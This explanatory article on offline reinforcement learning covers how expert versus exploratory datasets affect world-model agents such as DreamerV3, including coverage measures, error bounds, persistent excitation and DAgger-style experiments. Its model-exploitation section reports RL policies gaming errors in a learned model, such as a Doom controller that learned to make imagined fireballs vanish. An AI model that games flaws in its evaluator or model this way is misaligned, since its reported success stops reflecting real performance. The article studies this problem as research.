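# Exploratory versus expert offline data and the robustness of world-model reinforcement-learning agents

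## What are world-model agents, and what distinguishes expert from exploratory data?

A world-model agent is a program that learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, and uses those predictions to choose what to do. It is a type of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act in ways that increase a numerical reward. Many world-model agents collect their own experience while they learn. Others have to learn from existing recordings, for instance because an untrained robot could damage itself or hurt someone. These recordings can contain only skilled performance of the task, or they can also include wandering, play and failure. That choice may affect how well the trained agent handles situations that rarely appear in the recordings.

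### States, rewards and learned models

Reinforcement learning treats the world as a succession of states. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets and test tasks, gives the usual formal definition. A state *s* describes the situation at one moment, such as the joint angles and speeds of a robot. The agent takes an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(s′ | s, a) and gives the agent a reward *r*. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward over a run, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

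A world model is a learned substitute for P, and often for the reward as well. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), contrasts this narrow sense with a broad one that includes general-purpose simulators and large video generators. Research on what data an agent needs mostly concerns the narrow sense. With such a model, the agent can produce imagined rollouts, in which it starts from some state, picks an action, takes the model's predicted next state and reward, and continues from there without acting in the real environment.

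### How DreamerV3 learns

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, an agent that handles more than 150 tasks, from simulated walking robots to the video game Minecraft, with the same settings. In its world model, an encoder compresses the observation at each time step *t*, such as a camera image, into a short code zₜ. A recurrent network computes a memory hₜ from the previous memory, code and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). A dynamics predictor then predicts the code zₜ from the memory alone. Other networks predict the reward and whether the episode (one run of the task) continues, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the memory and the code, so that the code has to retain what the image contained.

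The world-model loss is a weighted sum of errors. These errors measure how far the decoder's image and the predicted reward and episode end differ from the recorded ones, and how far the guessed code is from the encoder's code. Imagination depends on this last error. When the two codes agree closely, the agent can run the model without images by feeding each guessed code back into the recurrent network in place of the encoder's code.

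Two further networks, the actor and the critic, learn from these runs. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return that will follow from a given state. The model and the actor generate rollouts with a horizon of 16 steps, starting from states in the recorded experience. Training makes an action more likely if its imagined return exceeds the critic's estimate, and adds a small bonus for varied behaviour. DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997. If the reward were constant, the first 16 steps would make up less than 5 per cent of the total return, so the actor depends heavily on the critic to estimate rewards beyond the horizon. The critic learns mainly from imagined experience and, to a lesser extent, from recorded sequences.

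The whole procedure is a cycle, which Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, break into three steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happens in a replay buffer.
2. The world model trains on sequences drawn from the buffer.
3. The model generates imagined rollouts, and the actor and critic train on them.

This cycle uses recorded experience both to train the model and to supply the states from which imagination starts. The cycle's first step also helps correct the model's errors. If the actor has learned to head for a place where the model is wrong, the agent soon goes there and records what really happens, and the next round of training updates the model to match.

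### Planning at the moment of decision

Model-predictive control (MPC) uses the same kind of model to plan at every decision, and doesn't need an actor. The agent generates many candidate action sequences, runs each through the model, and selects the one with the highest total predicted reward. It carries out only the first part of that plan, observes the real state, and searches again. DreamerV3 does the equivalent work during training, and when it acts, it samples an action from the actor without lookahead.

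Replanning gives an MPC agent regular chances to recover from a bad prediction, but it requires much more computation per action. The agent is still exposed to the model's errors, because a search for high predicted reward will also find action sequences whose reward the model overestimates. Both uses of a model therefore risk model exploitation, in which a policy or plan is optimized toward states where the model wrongly predicts high reward. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) attributes this risk to rollouts that drift away from the recorded data.

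### Offline training and its datasets

Offline training removes the first step of the cycle. The agent receives a fixed set of recorded transitions, each with a state, an action, usually a reward, and the next state, and must learn the best policy it can from them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a driving company that cannot send a possibly unsafe controller onto the road to gather better data, and must work from logs of human drivers. The policy that produced the recordings is called the behaviour policy. It can be a person, a hand-written script, a trained network or a series of networks.

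Expert data comes from a behaviour policy that performs the task well, usually along a few similar routes. Researchers apply the label differently. In *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the expert always takes the action it rates highest, so its logs contain very little variation. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022), Lu, Ball and colleagues use an expert that chooses its actions with some randomness. Chen and colleagues split the replay buffer of a DreamerV3 agent at 500,000 steps and treat the later half as expert data, although the agent was still learning. Lu and colleagues trained an offline version of DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, on images of a simulated two-legged walker. It scored 4.8 out of 100 on their own expert data, but averaged 59.4 on another group's expert data for the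 same task, which was spread far more widely, though scores varied greatly between training runs.

Replay data contains everything an agent did while learning. The early portion shows varied and mostly poor behaviour, and the late portion approaches expert data. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) distinguishes medium-replay data, which stops when the agent reaches medium performance, from full-replay data, which continues until learning has converged.

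Random data comes from arbitrary actions. Like expert data, it can cover a narrow range of states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out that a random policy tries many actions only in the states it reaches. For example, a legged robot that moves at random spends most of its time on the floor.

Curiosity-driven exploration is a more deliberate way to collect broad data. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) ran eight such methods with no task reward, most of them for a million steps per environment. Some methods reward the agent for reaching states that a predictive model gets wrong, others for spreading its visits over the state space, and others for learning distinct skills. (Plan2Explore, which Chen and colleagues use, rewards disagreement among several models.) After collecting the data, Yarats and colleagues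 computed task rewards for each transition, so that one dataset could serve several tasks.

Play data lies between expert and exploratory data. A person, or a script that imitates one, handles objects with skilled movements but without working towards a fixed task. In *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), for example, a simulated robot arm repeatedly picks up a random block and sets it down somewhere else.

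Mixed data combines these sources. Fu and colleagues combine equal amounts of expert and weaker behaviour, while the mixed sets in *A Dataset Perspective* are 80 per cent random and 20 per cent expert data. Data can also be mixed within a single log. In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) recorded 100,000 steps of each of 26 Atari games with an expert that took a random action with probability 1 − log₁₀(1 + i)/5 at step *i*. That probability starts at 1, falls to 0.4 by step 1,000 and nears zero at the end, so roughly 9 per cent of all actions are random. Kim's reasons were that purely random play never reaches the later stages of some games, and that a model trained on a deterministic expert typically collapses once the imagined agent strays slightly from the expert's path.

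Despite this variety, Chen and colleagues say that current efforts to build large datasets focus mostly on expert behaviour. One reason is imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy a demonstrator and, as Fu and colleagues note, generally requires expert demonstrations. Another is that exploration can be dangerous or expensive. *A Dataset Perspective* lists damaged machines, accidents involving people and financial losses among its possible risks. However, Park and colleagues argue that diverse, imperfect data is much cheaper to collect than a curated expert set. Both can be true, since letting an operator play with blocks costs little, while sending random commands to a heavy arm may be very expensive.

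### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the extent to which a dataset contains the state-action pairs that a given policy, or any policy, would visit. A small invented maze shows how to count it. The maze is a five-by-five grid with walls between some of the squares. The agent starts in one corner, and an episode ends when it reaches the goal in the opposite corner or has made 100 moves. It can try to go up, down, left or right from each of the 24 squares other than the goal, which makes 24 × 4 = 96 state-action pairs. Trying to move into a wall counts as an action but leaves the agent where it was. The agent loses one point per move, and the shortest route takes eight moves.

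An expert walks the same shortest route 100 times. The log has 800 moves but only eight distinct pairs, each with 100 visits. An explorer wanders for eight episodes of 100 moves without reaching the goal. This log also has 800 moves, but they cover 72 distinct pairs, 32 with 15 visits each and 40 with 8 visits each.

The simplest measure is the share of all pairs that appear at least once. Entropy also reflects how evenly the visits are spread. If *p* is the fraction of moves that went to a given pair, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the pairs in the log. It is zero when every move repeats one pair, and it reaches its maximum here, log₂ 96 or 6.58 bits, when the visits are spread equally over all 96. The expert log has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The exploratory log has an entropy of 0.6 × log₂(800/15) + 0.4 × log₂(100), or 6.10 bits, equivalent to even use of about 69 pairs.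 Two more logs are useful for comparison, one with the expert's route repeated ten times as often and one from a faulty agent that pushes against the same wall for eight whole episodes.

| Log | Moves | Average return | Distinct pairs | Share of 96 pairs | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 800 | −8 | 8 | 8.3% | 3.00 |
| Expert, ten times longer | 8,000 | −8 | 8 | 8.3% | 3.00 |
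| Exploratory | 800 | −100 | 72 | 75.0% | 6.10 |
| Stuck against a wall | 800 | −100 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.00 |

*A Dataset Perspective* defines standard scores for a dataset's breadth and quality. The coverage score divides the number of distinct pairs in the dataset by the number in a reference dataset of equal size, usually a learning agent's replay data. With the exploratory log as the reference, the expert log would score 8/72, or 0.11. The quality score places the dataset's average return on a scale from the worst observed behaviour (0) to the best (1), so the expert log scores 1 and the exploratory log scores 0.

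The overall share of pairs covered can mislead because it counts useful and useless pairs alike. The expert log contains every pair on the best route. The exploratory log covers nine times as many pairs but lacks the final move onto the goal, which one expert episode would add. For this reason, *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a study of factory scheduling, adds a third measure, which is how densely the data surrounds the states that a high-quality policy uses.

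Counting distinct states is difficult outside toy mazes. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so almost every recorded state is unique, and the count is not very informative unless researchers first decide which states to treat as the same. *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that the problem becomes exponentially harder as the number of dimensions grows, and that the outer limits of the state space may be unknown. Reported coverage figures for realistic robots are therefore approximations that depend on how researchers group states.

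### Size, quality and coverage

The four logs show why an experiment has to vary these properties separately. Ten times as much expert data adds no coverage. The exploratory log contains 72 times as many pairs as the stuck log, although both have the same size and the same poor return. Bad behaviour is therefore not necessarily exploratory, and a study that compares "expert" with "suboptimal" data does not show which property made the difference.

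Lu and colleagues' results for the simulated walker come close to separating the effects of dataset size, quality and coverage. Their expert and mixed datasets each held 100,000 transitions, and the mixed set was the early replay data of a learning agent. Behaviour in the expert set averaged 97.0 out of 100, and the offline Dreamer agent trained on it scored 4.8. Behaviour in the mixed set averaged only 14.5, but the agent trained on it scored 56.5. Neither size nor quality explains the higher score, so coverage is the likelier cause, although the experiment did not vary coverage alone. Five times as much expert data raised the score only to 7.1, while the same increase in random data raised it from 28.7 to 49.9.

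Data quality still matters for other kinds of learner. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, scored 91.5 on the same expert data and 16.5 on the mixed data. It has no world model and does not need to predict the results of actions the expert never took.

### Distribution shift and four meanings of robustness

Distribution shift is a difference between the states and actions in the training data and those the agent encounters later. An offline world-model agent can encounter it in imagination, when the actor tries actions that the data lacks, and in the real environment, when the trained policy reaches new states. States that are rare or absent in the training data are out-of-distribution (OOD) states.

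*A Dataset Perspective* traces such shifts to their sources by splitting the probability of a recorded transition into factors:

p(s, a, r, s′) = p(s) × π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′)

These factors are the probabilities of being in a state, choosing an action there, arriving in the next state, and receiving a certain reward. Each can change, and "robust" means something different depending on which one does.

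The easiest test is whether the agent can stay on course from its usual start. The environment is the same as in the recordings. Only the policy π differs, because the learned policy never matches the behaviour policy exactly, and small differences in action lead to different states. In Chen and colleagues' point-mass maze, for example, the agent always starts at the top left and has to reach a goal at the bottom right.

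Recovering from new starts or disturbances is more demanding. If someone shoves the robot or sets it down in an unusual place, the state distribution p(s) changes immediately, but the physics and the task stay the same. Data from the same environment could therefore in principle contain everything the agent needs, provided that the behaviour policy visited such states.

The reward changes when the agent has to pursue new goals. Yarats and colleagues test this case by collecting one dataset with a simulated walker and using it to train separate policies for standing, walking and running. Park and colleagues evaluate each agent on five different goals per task. A log of one expert route may contain very little information about how to reach a different destination, even from the same starting point.

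New layouts or dynamics change P itself. Lu and colleagues recorded walkers with four leg lengths and tested the agents on two unseen lengths within that range and two beyond it. Broad coverage of the state-action space is less certain to help here. Even a log with all 96 pairs of the toy maze contains no data from a maze with walls in different places, so to succeed in that second maze, the model would have to have learned something general about walls and movement.

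## Why does the coverage of the data limit a policy trained inside a learned model?

A world model can predict its own training data almost perfectly and still lead to a bad policy. Training measures the model's error on the recorded states and actions, but the agent's performance depends on the error in the states its new policy reaches and the actions it takes there. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) derived a bound on how badly the policy can do given this mismatch.

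In one example, an expert flies a helicopter along a desired path, and a program fits a model to the recordings and computes the policy with the lowest predicted cost. That policy differs slightly from the expert's, so the helicopter drifts into states that are not in the recordings, where the model is unreliable.

Optimization makes this worse because it compares many policies and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost. It therefore favours policies that benefit from the model's errors by entering rarely recorded regions whose cost the model underestimates. If the model instead overestimates a region's cost, the policy stays away and the mistake may never matter.

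### The bound

Ross and Bagnell analyse a procedure they call Batch, which is offline training in its simplest form. It samples state-action pairs from a fixed distribution ν, records the next state for each, fits a transition model, and computes a policy π̂ with low cost in that model. The costs themselves need no learning. Their Theorem 3.1 compares π̂ with any other policy π′:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_oc + ½ [c(π̂) + c(π′)] × H × ε_prd

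- J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π in the real environment, with later costs discounted by γ. Lower is better.
- π′ is the policy one hopes to match, such as the expert's.
- ε_oc is the planning error, meaning how much cheaper π′ is than π̂ inside the learned model. It is at most zero if the planner finds the model's best policy.
- ε_prd is the prediction error. For one state-action pair, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every next state, which runs from 0 (a perfect prediction) to 2 (no overlap). ε_prd averages this over ν.
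- H = γC/(1 − γ)², where C is the gap between the highest and lowest possible cost of one step. It converts prediction error into cost.
- c(π) is the mismatch coefficient. If D(s, a) is the discounted share of time that π spends on a pair in the real environment, c(π) is the largest value of D(s, a)/ν(s, a) over all pairs.

Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, explain the result as two uses of the simulation lemma, a standard theorem about imperfect models. Write Ĵ for a policy's cost inside the learned model. The difference between the two real costs then splits into three parts:

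J(π̂) − J(π′) = [J(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π′)] + [Ĵ(π′) − J(π′)]

The middle bracket is the planning error. Each outer bracket is the gap between one policy's real and predicted cost. The simulation lemma limits this gap to H/2 times the model's average error on the state-action pairs that policy visits. That average is at most c(π) × ε_prd, because no pair is more than c(π) times as common under the policy as in the data. Adding the planning error and the two bounds gives the theorem.

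The coefficient c(π′) measures how well the data covers the target policy, the one we hope to match. Ross and Bagnell consider this factor inevitable, since no method can compete with a policy that spends its time in states the data barely covers. The coefficient c(π̂) measures how well the data covers the policy that training produces. Nobody knows that policy when collecting the data, so a guarantee has to allow for every policy that training might produce. When the expert is the target, pure expert data gives c(π′) its best possible value, 1, but places no limit on c(π̂).

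The toy maze shows how this kind of coverage differs from a count of distinct pairs. With the expert log, c is infinite for any policy that departs from the expert's moves. The exploratory log covers many more pairs, but c is still infinite for the expert's route because the log lacks the final move. Adding one expert episode to that log makes c finite but still large. Ignoring discounting, the final move makes up 1 in 8 of the expert's moves but only 1 in 808 of the moves in the log, a ratio of 101.

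### A worked example

As an illustration, let the discount be 0.9 and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The total cost then lies between 0 and 10, and H = 0.9/0.1² = 90. Suppose planning is perfect and the prediction error is 0.001.

| Data | Where the learned policy goes | c(π′) | c(π̂) | Most it can lose to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Same distribution as the expert | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
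| Expert | Spends 0.2 of its time on a pair that makes up 0.001 of the data | 1 | 200 | 9.05 |
| Uniform over 50 pairs | Anywhere | at most 50 | at most 50 | 4.5 |

The jump from 0.09 to about 9 comes from averaging. If the model is perfect everywhere else, its error on the rare pair can be as large as 1, meaning half the probability is in the wrong place, while its average error over the data is still only 0.001. A policy that spends a fifth of its time on that pair faces an average error of 0.2. In uniform data the pair has a weight of 0.02, so with the same average error of 0.001, the error there can't exceed 0.05.

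Uniform data halves the worst case in this example, but it weakens the guarantee for a policy that stays on the expert's route from 0.09 to 4.5. It may also make the model less accurate on that route, because it samples the route less often. In 5,000 uniform transitions, each of the 50 pairs appears 100 times. An expert who uses eight pairs equally would record each of them 625 times. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the count, so the expert's data would give estimates on the route that are about 2.5 times as precise.

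Ross and Bagnell conclude that a uniform distribution is often the best choice for Batch when it is possible. Uniform sampling is often impossible, however, because it usually requires being able to place the system in any chosen state. The coefficients can also grow with the number of state-action pairs, which is enormous for a realistic robot.

Collecting more of the same data is a poor substitute for coverage. It reduces the sampling part of ε_prd, typically in proportion to one over the square root of the number of transitions, but does not change the mismatch coefficients. Bringing the bound from 9.05 back to 0.09 would require cutting the prediction error by a factor of about 100, which would take roughly 10,000 times as much expert data. Even that much data would not be enough if the pair never appears, or if no model in the chosen class can represent the true dynamics, which Ross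 and Bagnell call the agnostic case. In the agnostic case, part of the error remains however much data is collected, and the mismatch coefficients multiply it.

### Covering pairs is easier than covering whole runs

A learned model has an advantage over methods that reuse whole recorded runs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) illustrates this with an environment that has one state and two actions. The behaviour policy picks actions at random, and the task is to evaluate a policy that always picks the same one. Importance sampling, which reweights recorded runs by how likely the new policy was to produce them, needs runs that match the new policy at every step. If runs last 20 steps, only about one in a million will match. A model only needs enough examples of each action, and each action makes up about half the data.

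Exploratory data can therefore be useful even if no recorded run completes the task, because the model can join pieces of different runs, provided that the data covers each piece. But this advantage depends on how the model learns. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, constructs an environment in which a model trained only to predict future rewards can need exponentially many runs, even though the data covers every relevant pair well.

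Theorists distinguish all-policy coverage, where the data covers every policy the algorithm might try, from single-policy coverage, where it covers one good policy. Ross and Bagnell's Batch algorithm requires all-policy coverage, but single-policy coverage is often enough for pessimistic algorithms.

### Model exploitation

Model exploitation occurs when a policy comes to depend on errors in the learned model that favour it. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), researchers had written about "model bias" and "compounding error" since at least the early 2010s, but the term "model exploitation" became standard only after two papers from 2018 and 2019.

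The earlier of these, Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), used a task from the video game Doom in which the agent has to dodge fireballs for up to 2,100 time steps. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of a random policy, trained a world model on them, and trained a small controller entirely inside the model. In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which works in the real game.

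They then varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its predictions are, and compared survival times:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Controllers that scored nearly perfectly in the imagined game did slightly worse in the real game than a random policy, which survives for 210 steps. Adding randomness to the imagined game made the model's mistakes harder for controllers to rely on, but too much randomness made the game too hard to learn from.

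Random recordings therefore don't prevent model exploitation, although thin coverage was not the only cause here. At a temperature of 0.10, the model almost always generated its most likely outcome, and the monsters in that version of the game never fired. The controller also had access to the model's internal memory, which made flaws easier to find.

Better data can reduce model exploitation but probably can't remove it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a model as exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from their true values. For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that every imperfect model has such a pair, unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. The proof requires a set of policies that includes every small variation of at least one of them. It still applies if the set contains only nearly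 optimal policies.

The paper also gives an upper limit on the size of these reversals. Let δ be the model's largest error on any state-action pair, measured as the share of probability assigned to the wrong outcomes, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model can rate one policy higher by more than x while the other is actually better by more than x only if x is below about δ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount. This limit is 100δ for a discount of 0.9 and 10,000δ for 0.99. For DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, it would be about 111,000δ, far more than the highest possible return of 333 unless δ is tiny. Actual reversals may be much smaller than the limit, but a single badly covered pair can determine the limit because δ is the largest error on any pair.

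*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) also argues that a learned model is vulnerable to exploitation where data coverage is thin. Its method asks people which of two imagined rollouts looks more realistic and uses their answers to correct the model, mainly where the model is most uncertain. This reduced exploitation in several small simulated environments.

### Compounding model error

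A small error early in an imagined rollout can lead to a state slightly outside the recorded trajectories, where the model's next error is likely to be larger.

The factor H in Ross and Bagnell's bound contains 1/(1 − γ) twice. One is there because a single wrong transition can affect all later costs, and the other because the model can make a new mistake at every step. Jiang notes that the error, as a share of the largest possible total, grows only in proportion to the horizon. Almost every method that learns from single transitions does at least as badly, including many without a world model. Yet practitioners often find compounding error especially severe in world models.

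According to Jiang, practical training often minimizes the wrong one-step error. The theory requires the predicted probabilities of next states to be close to the true ones. Many models instead predict a single next state and minimize its distance from the recorded one, for example pixel by pixel. If a ball can bounce left or right, a blurred ball in the middle has a small pixel error but never occurs in reality. Jiang cites evidence that models of raw pixels easily generate such impossible states. Broader recordings can't cover them, because no real behaviour produces them. A distance-based error is adequate when similar states have similar values, as in many simple control problems.

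The classical theory can also be too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof adds the same amount of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. They instead track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions. If the model misplaces 1 per cent of the probability per step, the overlap after *t* steps is at least 0.99ᵗ, which is 85 per cent after 16 steps and 37 per cent after 100.

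With a discount of 0.9 and a prediction error of 0.2 in every state, the classical formula bounds the value error at 9 out of 10, while Lobel and Parr's formula bounds it at 4.7. For a prediction error of 0.001, both bounds are about 0.045. The bound of 9.05 in the worked example is therefore best read as an upper limit, which a policy reaches only if the errors fall in the most damaging places.

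Zidan and colleagues note that keeping rollouts short is a common defence. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which describes an agent that plans with a learned model, reports a case where this may be enough. The agent's predicted and actual returns stayed close on a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper tentatively attributes this to a short planning horizon combined with replanning at every step. The result covers a single task, and the paper warns that models of other environments may be less accurate.

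### Persistent excitation

Control engineers met the coverage problem long before deep learning. They call the task of learning a system's dynamics from measurements system identification, and since the 1970s they have required the measurements to be persistently exciting. Borghesi, Baroncini and colleagues (2025), in *On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, define the condition for a signal *w*, which can be the state and action stacked into one vector. There must be a window length *T* and a positive number α such that, for every starting time *t*,

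Σ w_τ w_τᵀ ≥ αI, summed from τ = t to τ = t + T,

where *I* is the identity matrix. In words, the signal must vary by at least a minimum amount in every direction within every window. A signal that varies in only some directions is partially exciting.

A one-dimensional example shows how a good controller can produce poor training data. Suppose that the true system is x′ = 1.2x + 0.7u, where x is the distance from a target, u is the action and x′ is the next distance. An expert always chooses u = −x, so the distance halves at every recorded step. The model x′ = 0.5x + 0u fits these recordings perfectly, however many there are. If the reward penalises actions at all, the best policy in that model is to do nothing, but in the true system the distance then grows by 20 per cent per step.

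*Minimum Input Design for Direct Data-driven Property Identification of Unknown Linear Systems* (2022) gives the matching test for a noise-free linear system with *n* state variables and *m* action variables. The stacked states and actions must have rank *n* + *m*, meaning that they vary in *n* + *m* independent directions. The example needs a rank of 2, but its rank is 1 because the expert's action is always a fixed multiple of the state. Small random changes to the expert's actions would raise the rank to 2, and the data would then determine both numbers.

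Random noise is also the standard remedy in theory. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) notes that most results on learning linear systems from limited data rely on it and that finding better ways to excite a system "remains quite open". Borghesi and colleagues add that an input rich enough for one system may not be rich enough for another.

Ross and Bagnell object that these methods assume the true system belongs to the class of models under consideration. If the system is linear, data that excites every direction identifies a linear model that is accurate everywhere. But the linear model that best fits a nonlinear system overall may fit poorly where the controller needs accuracy.

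Vemula and colleagues built a small example of this failure. The learner had to choose between a model that was wrong only at the state where the decision mattered and a model that was right there but wrong everywhere else. It picked the first model because it was selecting for low prediction error in the ordinary sense, and it then made a bad decision using that model.

### Why Abbeel and Ng could do without exploration

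An earlier theorem seems to contradict this. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner with a teacher's demonstrations needs no explicit exploration to perform about as well as the teacher. They had a practical reason to avoid exploration, which had caused their autonomous helicopter's first crash. To explore its limits, a human pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges until the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

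Their algorithm works as follows:

1. A teacher performs the task several times, and the learner records the states and actions and estimates the teacher's average reward.
2. The learner fits a model to all the data so far.
3. It computes a nearly optimal policy for that model.
4. It runs the policy on the real system and adds the results to the data.
5. It stops if the policy scored about as well as the teacher, and otherwise returns to step 2.

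The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and systems whose dynamics are linear in known features. With high probability, the algorithm stops with a policy at most α worse than the teacher. The number of rounds grows only polynomially with 1/α, the length of the task and the size of the system.

The proof shows how a policy's failure helps improve the model. After enough demonstrations, the model correctly estimates how well the teacher's policy performs. In the model, the new policy performs at least as well as the teacher's, since the learner could have chosen the teacher's policy instead. If the new policy does clearly worse in reality, the model must have overestimated it, so the policy must visit state-action pairs that the model gets wrong. Running the policy provides data on what really happens there. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate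 enough.

The learner therefore explores as a side effect of running its mistaken policies, which reach the gaps that matter, and step 4 fills those gaps. An offline agent stops after step 3 of the first round, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the policy it has at that point. In Ross and Bagnell's terms, demonstrations address c(π′), and running the learned policies addresses c(π̂).

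The demonstrations have to cover the right parts of the state space, but they don't have to be good. Abbeel and Ng remark that the proof only requires the first model to be accurate for at least one good policy, so bad demonstrations are enough if they happen to visit those parts.

### Half exploration, half current policy

Abbeel and Ng's proof still assumes that the model class contains the true system. Ross and Bagnell dropped that assumption and changed the mix of data by adapting DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an imitation-learning algorithm. In each round, half the new transitions come from the exploration distribution ν and half from running the current policy. The learner then refits the model to all the data collected so far and computes the next policy.

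Since the training data now includes each learned policy's own states, c(π̂) disappears from the bound:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_oc + c(π′) × H × ε_prd

Here π̂ is the best policy from all the rounds, and the two errors are averages over the rounds. In the worked example, with ν equal to the expert's distribution, the bound is 0.09 whichever states the learned policies visit. But it is harder to keep ε_prd low, because the models now have to predict the learned policies' states as well as the expert's. If no model in the class can do both, the guarantee is weak, but the training error will be high, whereas Batch can fail even when its training error is low.

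This also changes which data is best to start with. The safest ν for Batch is often uniform, but the ideal ν for the iterative method is the distribution of a nearly optimal policy, so expert data becomes a good choice once the agent can also collect its own. Later methods for adding self-generated data use schedules other than Ross and Bagnell's even split.

### The helicopter experiment

Ross and Bagnell tested the idea in Abbeel and Ng's helicopter simulator, which has 21 state variables and four controls. One task was to hover under strong random forces, with either no control delay or a one-step delay. The delay creates dynamics that their linear models can't represent. The other task was a "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles an axis four times with its nose pointing inwards.

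The experiments compared Batch and DAgger with three exploration distributions: slightly noisy states and actions near the desired path, an expert controller, and the same controller with noise added to its actions. Every method collected the same amount of data in each task, and each experiment was repeated with 20 random seeds.

| Task | Transitions per round | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
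| Hover, no delay | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Hover, delay of one step | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Nose-in funnel | 500 | 100 | 50,000 |

DAgger beat Batch in all three settings and performed well with every exploration distribution. In each hovering task, Batch did well with only one of the three distributions. DAgger's hovering policy eventually outperformed the expert controller, which relied on a linear approximation of the true dynamics around the hover point. The noise often pushed the helicopter far from that point, and DAgger fitted its model to the states its policies reached.

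Abbeel and Ng's algorithm improved at first and then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of expert data after the first round. After 100 rounds, expert data made up only about 1 per cent of the total, so a model that couldn't fit everything could fit that data poorly with little increase in its overall error. A model-free method, given 500 transitions per round instead of 100, still had an average total cost of about 15,000 on the hovering task after 100 rounds.

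The experiment supports the claim that mismatch, and not just a shortage of data, limited Batch's performance. It doesn't compare expert data with broadly exploratory data, because all three distributions stayed fairly close to the desired flight. The models were also linear and much simpler than a neural world model.

Vemula and colleagues later tested the same principle with neural networks on simulated walking robots. They took MBPO, an agent that learns from its own experience and short imagined rollouts, and gave its model extra transitions from an existing dataset, 50,000 for a humanoid and 10,000 for each of the other robots. Across five random seeds, the agent needed less real interaction to reach a given score. The extra transitions increased both the amount of data and its coverage, so the gain can't be attributed to coverage alone.

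Vemula and colleagues' own method also starts the policy's training from states in the exploration data, instead of wherever the current policy leads. In a maze with sparse rewards, where the data offered only partial coverage and a few expert runs, it clearly outperformed the version that used the data for the model alone. They attribute this to the policy having less opportunity to exploit errors elsewhere in the model. However, the method depends more on the exploration data, because in their bound the mismatch coefficient multiplies the planning error as well as the prediction error.

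## What happens when a world-model agent is trained offline on expert data alone?

Chen and colleagues ran a comparison similar to Ross and Bagnell's, but with a neural world model instead of a linear one. They trained DreamerV3 for one million environment steps on each of 31 tasks, with three random seeds, and compared agents that collect their own experience with agents that learn from another agent's recordings. The offline agents usually did worse, and worse still when they had only the later, more skilled half of the recordings.

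Eighteen of the tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, which simulates bodies such as walkers, a running "cheetah" and a ball in a maze. These are nine tasks, each with one version in which the agent sees camera images and another in which it receives direct measurements such as positions and speeds. Eight more tasks use a simulated robot arm, and five are simplified Atari games.

### Three agents and one set of recordings

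The Active agent is an ordinary online DreamerV3 agent. The other two learn from its data and differ in when they receive it.

| Agent | Training data | Do its own mistakes enter the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Its own replay buffer, which grows as it acts | Yes |
| Passive | The Active agent's complete buffer, from the first update onwards | No |
| Tandem | The same batches as the Active agent, in the same order | No |

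The Passive agent represents ordinary offline training. It can learn from successful runs immediately, which is an advantage over the Active agent, which first has to discover how to succeed. Chen and colleagues let the Passive agent act during training to plot its progress on the same scale, but discarded the resulting data.

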